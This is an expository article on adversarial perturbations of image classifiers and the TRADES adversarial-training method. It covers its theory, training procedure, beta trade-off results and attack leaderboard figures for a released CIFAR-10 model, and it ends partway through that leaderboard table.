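# TRADES adversarial training and the transfer of small perturbations between image classifiers

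## Image classifiers and small adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by making a computed change to the pixels, so slight that the picture looks the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) called these altered pictures adversarial examples. TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019), is a method of training classifiers to resist such changes by adding a term to the training loss. The changes also tend to transfer from one classifier to another, so a change computed on a TRADES network can mislead networks the attacker had no access to.

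Most of the experiments use one of three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every position. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1. The network puts these numbers through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable constants are its weights, written θ, and ends with one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

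$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest probability. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that get the correct label.

The error in a prediction is usually measured by cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss through many small adjustments to the weights.

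The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two output distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.6, 0.4) for an altered copy. The divergence from the first output to the second is about 0.23, and with the order swapped it is 0.31. Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence does not require the correct label, so it is a natural measure of how far a prediction has moved. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, explains that the TRADES penalty is a measure of this kind.

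A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a function. Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixel values, written $\nabla_x L$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass, so finding the attacker's gradient takes little compute.

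Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the surface between them, where the two highest scores tie. A successful adversarial perturbation is a short move that takes the point across this surface.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small perturbations can change a classifier's output because images have so many dimensions. Take a single score that is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel value moves by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 0.9. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by less than 0.02. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised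 that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. The contrast with random noise also appears in real networks. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left digits barely readable but still correctly classified about half the time.

### The perturbation budget

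Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition of an adversarial example that most of the field uses. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier labels correctly. An image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label, all its pixel values are valid, and its distance from $x$ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers do not require the classifier to have labeled the original image correctly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to count any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds.

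Two measures of distance matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length.

The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 values in an image change at once by up to 8 levels each, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. An l2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across the image. The common CIFAR-10 figure of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 levels to one value and none elsewhere, or a little over two levels to every value. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, so results under the two norms are not comparable. Croce and Hein's tests use an l-infinity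 budget of 0.3 for MNIST, whose images are close to pure black and white. For ImageNet, they use 4/255 in l-infinity or 3 in l2.

The norm is a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person. According to Goodfellow, its practical use is to extend a known label to nearby unlabelled images, so that a computer can score an attack without asking a person. The measure is imperfect. A slightly rotated photograph looks unchanged but is very far from the original in either norm. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) altered images within limits taken from earlier work, and people often labelled the results differently from the originals.

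### Computing a perturbation

The simplest attack is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's fast gradient sign method computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. This would be the best use of an l-infinity budget if the loss were linear around $x$, and it often works even though the loss is not. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows an image of a robin that a standard network recognised with 98% confidence but mislabelled after one such step of 4/255.

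Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside its permitted band back to the edge of the band. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of two levels each with a budget of eight levels on CIFAR-10. Seven such steps in one direction would cover fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

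Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

Croce and Hein found that the conjecture fails for many defences, partly because of the loss function. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero. Computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this state without changing any predicted label. Such vanishing gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

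Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is $-(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})$, where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick above no longer hides anything. AutoAttack runs a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
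- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores and no gradients at all.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The reported robust accuracy is the share of images that none of them breaks. It is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since an untried attack might break more images.

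Using a variety of attacks matters in practice. For one CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.3% natural accuracy, APGD-CE only lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while the full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. For another, FAB did not lower accuracy, but Square Attack alone cut it from 79.3% to 20.4%. Across 49 published models without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

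### What the attacker wants and has access to

The attacks above are untargeted in their basic form, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label $t$. The gradient-sign step then becomes $x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$, with a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss for $t$. The targeted goal is stricter, and sometimes it is the only useful one. Goodfellow's example is a face-recognition lock, where an intruder gains nothing from being mistaken for a random stranger.

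Attacks also differ in the access they require to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit images to the target model and observe its output, which may be all the class probabilities or only a label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network, the source model, and applies it to the target model without querying the target. AutoAttack includes three white-box attacks and one query-based attack, Square Attack, but no transfer attacks.

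The term "black-box" is best read with caution because surveys define it differently. Guo and colleagues apply it to both query-based and transfer attacks, whereas *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reserves it for transfer attacks and calls query-based attacks grey-box. Some attacks combine the two approaches. For example, an attacker may query the target to train a source model that imitates it.

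White-box access is in principle the hardest test, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat white-box robustness as implying robustness to weaker attackers, but not the reverse. The implication holds for true worst-case robustness but can fail for measured robustness, because gradient masking may keep a white-box search from finding perturbations while the model remains vulnerable to those made on other models.

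### Training against the attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy already trained networks on a half-and-half mixture of ordinary and gradient-sign images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this cut the error rate under the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that later work, TRADES included, starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

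The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for given weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this highest loss small on average over images and their labels. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies treating the worst perturbation as fixed when updating the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the procedure is justified mostly by the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

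In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration of adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration. Methods that use less computation can fail. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations learned to handle those particular images but had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also needs large networks, because a decision boundary that avoids a whole box around every training image has to be more complex than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

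Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% natural accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained on unaltered images. Under white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% with one gradient-sign step, 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% with AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work.

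## What TRADES trains a network to do

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training minimizes a single term, the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image. This term covers both images the network misclassifies unaltered and images it classifies correctly until a small perturbation changes its answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss. The name TRADES abbreviates "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

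### Natural error and boundary error

The theory covers two classes, with labels +1 and −1. The network outputs one number, $f(x)$, and predicts its sign, so $f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is right. Let $B(x,\varepsilon)$ be the set of images within the perturbation budget of $x$. The derivation uses three error rates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) &= \Pr[\,f(X)Y \le 0\,] \\
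\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) &= \Pr[\,f(X')Y \le 0 \text{ for some } X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)\,] \\
\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f) &= \Pr[\,f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } X \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of the decision boundary}\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Robust error is the share that a perfect attacker could make it get wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to cross it. The three satisfy

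$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

This identity is exact because each image that adds to the robust error does so for exactly one of two reasons. Either the network mislabels it without any perturbation, or the network labels it correctly and a permitted perturbation changes that label.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of 54.2%, measured with twenty PGD steps, which consists of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error. A stronger attack would raise the estimate of the boundary error without changing the natural error.

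### A problem that forces a choice

A classifier cannot always make both terms small. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which each input is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide the interval, and their labels alternate between −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes.

The Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely label at every point, follows the stripes exactly and has a natural error of 0. But every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can flip every prediction, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that predicts +1 everywhere gets half the points wrong, but it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2.

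A compromise classifier that follows the stripes on the left half of the interval and answers +1 on the right half has a natural error of about 1/4 and a robust error of about 3/4. Which classifier is best depends on how much weight the designer puts on boundary error. If the aim is to minimise natural error plus $w$ times boundary error, the Bayes classifier scores $w$ and the constant classifier scores 1/2, so the constant classifier is better when $w$ exceeds 1/2. In TRADES, beta plays the role of $w$.

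### From error rates to a loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly. Each image contributes either 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the error rate unchanged, and the gradient is zero. The standard remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss instead. This is a function φ that gradient descent can lower, and it is large when $f(x)y$ is negative and small when $f(x)y$ is well above zero.

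The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, a condition that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe studied in 2006. Take a point where the label is +1 with probability η, and let α be the score that the network gives it. The expected loss there is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss among scores that do not have the right sign is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. Minimising such a loss at each point gives the more likely label.

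The hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, meets the condition. With η = 0.8, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. Among scores of zero or below, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1.0. The gap of 0.6 equals the extra error from choosing the less likely label, which is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. For any calibrated loss, an excess error of θ implies an excess loss of at least ψ(θ), where ψ is a function determined by the loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, an excess error of 0.6 implies an excess loss of at least 0.28 with base-2 logarithms.

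The paper's first theorem combines this relation with the error identity. For every data distribution, every classifier $f$ and every λ > 0,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on unaltered images, and a star marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. The theorem also requires that $\phi$ is never negative and that $\phi(0) \geq 1$.

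The proof starts by subtracting $\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}$ from both sides of the identity, which leaves the excess natural error plus the boundary error. The definition of ψ bounds the excess natural error. The boundary error is at most the share of all images near the boundary, whether or not they are classified correctly. These are the images for which some permitted $X'$ gives $f(X')$ and $f(X)$ opposite signs, so their product is negative. Dividing the product by λ keeps it negative, and φ is at least 1 for negative values, so the average of the largest φ is at least the share of such images.

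The second term compares the network's output on an image with its output on a perturbed copy, and no longer includes the label $Y$. This comparison is the main difference between TRADES and earlier adversarial training.

### How tight the bound is

A second theorem shows in what sense the bound is tight. If φ also falls to zero for large positive scores, then for any excess robust error θ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. Therefore, no smaller bound of the same form can hold for all distributions and classifiers.

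This is a worst-case guarantee, proved with a special construction in which the distribution has two points and the classifier gives a negative score everywhere. The classifier has no decision boundary, so all its robust error is natural error, and the proof uses a λ small enough to make the second term negligible. The theorem therefore shows that the ψ part cannot be improved in general, but not that the second term closely estimates the boundary error for a network trained on photographs.

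Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on an easy task, distinguishing the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, with the hinge loss and a budget of 0.1. For four values of λ, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

### Where practice leaves the theory

TRADES turns the bound into a training objective by removing the constants and $\psi^{-1}$. It drops $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and relies on λ to make up for it. This is harmless for the hinge loss but less so for the logistic loss, where $\psi^{-1}$ is steep near zero, so an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with an excess error of nearly 0.12.

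The extension to many classes is by analogy. It replaces φ with a multi-class loss $\mathcal{L}$ such as cross-entropy, which is calibrated in the corresponding multi-class sense, and moves λ outside the loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X')) \Big\}$$

In the two-class bound, λ rescales the scores inside φ. Here 1/λ is an ordinary multiplier, and users of the method call it beta.

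The released code uses the KL divergence for the second term. In the notation of *SORA*, with the unaltered image first, the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x')\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the divergence the other way round. The original paper permits either order, but the two give somewhat different numbers, so a reimplementation needs to specify which it uses.

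Cross-entropy between the two outputs, with the clean output as the target, equals this KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, which measures how evenly that output spreads probability across the classes. The clean output is fixed during the search for $x'$, so using cross-entropy instead of KL divergence makes no difference there. The choice matters when training updates the weights, because minimizing cross-entropy would also push the clean output towards putting all its probability on one class.

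Using KL divergence also breaks the link to the theorem, which needs a second term of at least 1 whenever the label flips. Cross-entropy meets this requirement with two classes and base-2 logarithms, but KL divergence does not. For example, if the output moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the label flips but the divergence is only about 0.001. Training also only approximates the inner maximum. A search that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the penalty, so even a loss that satisfied the theorem would not give a guaranteed upper bound. The theory is therefore best read as motivation for the loss, and the robustness of the trained networks has to be tested empirically.

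### The training procedure

Each training step runs as follows, with the settings that the authors used on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of 128 images. Copy each image $x$ and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value, which gives the starting point $x'$.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ with respect to the pixels of $x'$. Move each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the divergence, then project $x'$ back to within 0.031 of $x$. Do this ten times.
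3. Compute the cross-entropy on $x$ and the divergence between the outputs for $x$ and the final $x'$. Add the first to beta times the second, average over the batch, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The noise is necessary because the divergence has zero gradient at the original image. When $x' = x$ the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. The sign of a zero gradient is also zero, so a search that started exactly at $x$ would never move. PGD against the correct label does not have this problem, because the cross-entropy normally has a nonzero gradient at the original image. The noise amounts to only about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels, so the gradient at the noised point is small. But the sign function discards the gradient's size, so the first step already moves almost every pixel value by the full 0.007.

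The search is for the permitted image whose output differs most from the clean output, in any direction, and it does not use the correct label. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, offers the same search as a standalone attack, with the same noise and divergence. Because the penalty does not require labels, it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

TRADES takes about as much computation as other adversarial training with the same number of search steps. It needs more memory because the weight update uses the network's calculations for both the clean and the perturbed image. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes the extra memory as an obstacle to using TRADES on large networks.

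### One image with numbers

Suppose a two-class network outputs (0.7, 0.3) for an image, with the true class first, and (0.5, 0.5) for its perturbed copy. Let beta be 6, the usual setting on CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy on the clean image is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.357$. The divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082$$

The TRADES loss is therefore 0.357 + 6 × 0.082 ≈ 0.85. Mądry and colleagues' loss for the same pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, though in practice the two searches would usually find different perturbed copies. The totals are on different scales, so the larger one does not mean a less robust network. The losses' slopes are more informative because they determine how training changes the scores.

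Under Mądry training, the loss falls with a slope of 0.5 as the true-class score on the perturbed image rises. The loss does not include the clean image, so the network's output on that image changes only because the network uses the same weights for both images.

The TRADES loss acts on both images. On the perturbed image, it pushes the true-class score up with a slope of 6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.2, towards the clean output of 0.7 rather than towards certainty. On the clean image, the cross-entropy raises the true-class score with a slope of 0.3, while the penalty lowers it with a slope of about 1.07, because making the clean prediction less confident also brings the two outputs together. The penalty has the larger slope for this image, so the step pushes towards a less confident answer on the clean image, although that answer was correct.

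With beta below about 1.7, the cross-entropy would push harder on the clean image than the opposing term does. The opposing push also weakens as the two outputs converge. If the perturbed output improved to (0.65, 0.35), the two pushes on the clean image would roughly cancel even at a beta of 6. This arithmetic treats the scores as if they could move separately, which they cannot in a real network. It still shows how a large beta could reduce natural accuracy. On images that are hard to classify, the penalty for differing outputs could outweigh the cross-entropy and lower the network's confidence in the correct class.

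The penalty rewards consistent outputs, whether or not they are correct. If the network outputs (0.2, 0.8) for the clean image and every nearby image, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy trains the network towards the true class. Mądry training instead trains the network to give every perturbed image its correct label.

Unlike Mądry training, TRADES in principle lets the designer set the balance between the two kinds of error. Whether it works better in practice depends partly on the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared the two losses for fine-tuning pretrained networks and found TRADES better overall, with the largest benefit for convolutional and hybrid architectures. The two losses performed about equally for attention-based architectures.

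### The contrast with adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, also penalises the difference between the outputs for a clean and a perturbed image. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each round first runs an ordinary attack against the correct label to find $X'$, and then minimises

$$\alpha\,\phi(f(X')Y) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(f(X)Y) + \|f(X) - f(X')\|_2/\lambda$$

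In logit pairing, the search for a perturbation raises the loss on the label, while the penalty measures the distance between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. In TRADES, the search maximises the penalty that the weight update then reduces. Unlike TRADES, logit pairing also includes a label loss on the perturbed image.

The two methods also measure distance differently. Logit pairing uses the Euclidean distance between the raw scores, known as logits, while TRADES uses the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities. Suppose the true-class probability in a two-class network falls from 0.999 to 0.99 in one case and from 0.7 to 0.5 in another. The first change leaves the prediction secure, and the second brings it to the boundary. If the two logits always sum to zero, the Euclidean distances are about 1.6 and 0.6, so logit pairing penalises the harmless change more. The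 KL divergences are about 0.007 and 0.082, so TRADES gives the larger penalty to the change that threatens the prediction.

In the notes to their code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that it is important for the second term to be classification-calibrated, unlike the distance in logit pairing. This now seems less like a strict requirement, because *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with a squared error and reports that this eased the observed trade-off.

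### The effect of beta

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of beta. They measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255. Six of the ten settings give the shape of the trade-off:

| Beta | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
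| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As beta increases, the network gains less robustness for each point of natural accuracy it loses. Between a beta of 0.1 and 1, it gains 18.2 points of accuracy under attack and loses 4.3 points of natural accuracy. Between 1 and 5, it gains 6.0 points and loses 5.3. The authors' notes recommend values from 1 to 10, and most later work uses 6. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing beta over the same range raised PGD accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The authors suggest this is because the task is easier.

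The loss of natural accuracy varies between experiments. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with beta at 1, 3 and 6. Natural accuracy stayed nearly flat, at 84.96%, 85.55% and 84.46%, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 43.66% to 48.58%.

They also directly measured the sensitivity to perturbations that the penalty is meant to reduce. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the largest change in output relative to the size of the perturbation, then averaged the results. A standard network scored 426 and a Mądry-trained network scored 26. TRADES scored 28 with a beta of 1 and 13 with a beta of 6. Raising beta makes the network's output flatter around each image, and by this measure TRADES can produce flatter networks than Mądry training.

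### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The striped example proves that some problems force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but it depends on stripes with opposite labels touching. Photographs of different things may lie much further apart, so the example does not prove that recognising cats and trucks forces the same choice.

Yang and colleagues, including Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, checked whether images with different labels are too far apart to share a perturbed copy. In CIFAR-10, two images can share one only if they are within 0.062 of each other in the l-infinity norm, which is twice the perturbation budget. The smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.212, and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image was 0.220. Differently labelled images were also far enough apart in Restricted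 ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are sufficiently separated. Their proof assumes that any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart and uses a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each of these distances by at most $r$, so the correct class is still at least as close as any other. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness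 is not intrinsic but results from current training methods.

The proof shows that the classifier exists but does not give a practical way to build it. The classifier depends on the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and a training set contains only a sample of those images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation among the images they have does not guarantee separation in the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

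Their training results point to the same difficulty. The TRADES network with a beta of 6 classified 98.9% of training images correctly but only 84.5% of test images, and the gap was 43 points under attack. When they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, natural accuracy rose to 84.7% and accuracy under PGD rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. These two improvements are good evidence that the original network was not at a fundamental limit. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off can disappear, because a standard network in the same experiments reached 93.8% natural accuracy.

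The main reply is that a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already proved that robust learning in a simple data model can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. Prach and Lampert (2024) give an extreme case in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*.

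Each data point in the construction has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one last coordinate that is tiny. The label is a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always equals the label. A classifier can therefore label every test point correctly using the tiny coordinate alone. But a small perturbation erases that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute the arbitrary function, which can only be learned by seeing its value at each combination of the large coordinates. The number of large coordinates grows with the size of the training set. For 50,000 training examples there are 22, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, so the examples cover little more than 1% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, and its average robust accuracy stays below 51%.

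Points with different labels in this construction differ in at least one large coordinate, so they are at least 2 apart. The data easily satisfy Yang and colleagues' separation condition, and a perfectly robust classifier exists. Separation alone therefore does not settle the matter. The construction is artificial, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the pattern in real images. Robust performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose reliably with the amount of training data. They also found directions in the images that account for very little of the variation between pictures but are enough for good ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier cannot rely on those directions. The robust networks in these experiments had built-in limits on how fast their output can change and were not trained with TRADES, so the results apply to robust classification generally.

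TRADES also benefits from more data. In a December 2019 talk, also called *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang reported that self-training on 500,000 extra images improved its robustness on CIFAR-10 by 5%. In lecture slides in *Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang (2025) says that adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy by 3% to 7%, and that the drop is smaller with a larger dataset and bigger with a larger budget.

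Other researchers explain the conflict between robustness and accuracy differently. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) cites a 2019 result by Nakkiran that a robust classifier can exist but be exponentially more complex than an accurate non-robust one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's view, that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple, as an alternative to blaming adversarial training itself. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the conflict to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the prediction to stay constant throughout the neighbourhood of an image. The paper argues that this demands too much smoothness. Under its own definition, the conflict disappears on average over the whole data distribution,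 but the paper acknowledges that a finite training set can still produce one.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the evidence suggests that the trade-off comes from limited data and current training methods. The striped example is a poor model of these images because they are so well separated. But no method has yet closed the gap. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which aims to raise both standard and robust accuracy, still says that gaining robustness through adversarial training always lowers standard accuracy.

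## How well TRADES holds up when attacked directly

Transfer results mean little without the target's accuracy under direct attack. The TRADES model with the longest record of white-box attacks is a CIFAR-10 network whose weights Zhang and colleagues published, inviting other researchers to attack it. It is a WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network 34 layers deep and ten times the basic width, with about 48 million weights. They trained it with beta at 6 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, and its natural accuracy is 84.92%.

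### The released CIFAR-10 model

Their leaderboard gives the network's accuracy on the 10,000 test images under each attack. These are the most informative rows:

| Attack | Entered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | initial entry | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | initial entry | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | initial entry | 56.43% |
| FAB | June 2019 | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% |
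| AutoAttack | initial entry | 53.08% |
| ODI-PGD | February 2020 | 53.01% |
| EWR-PGD | December 2020 | 52.92% |

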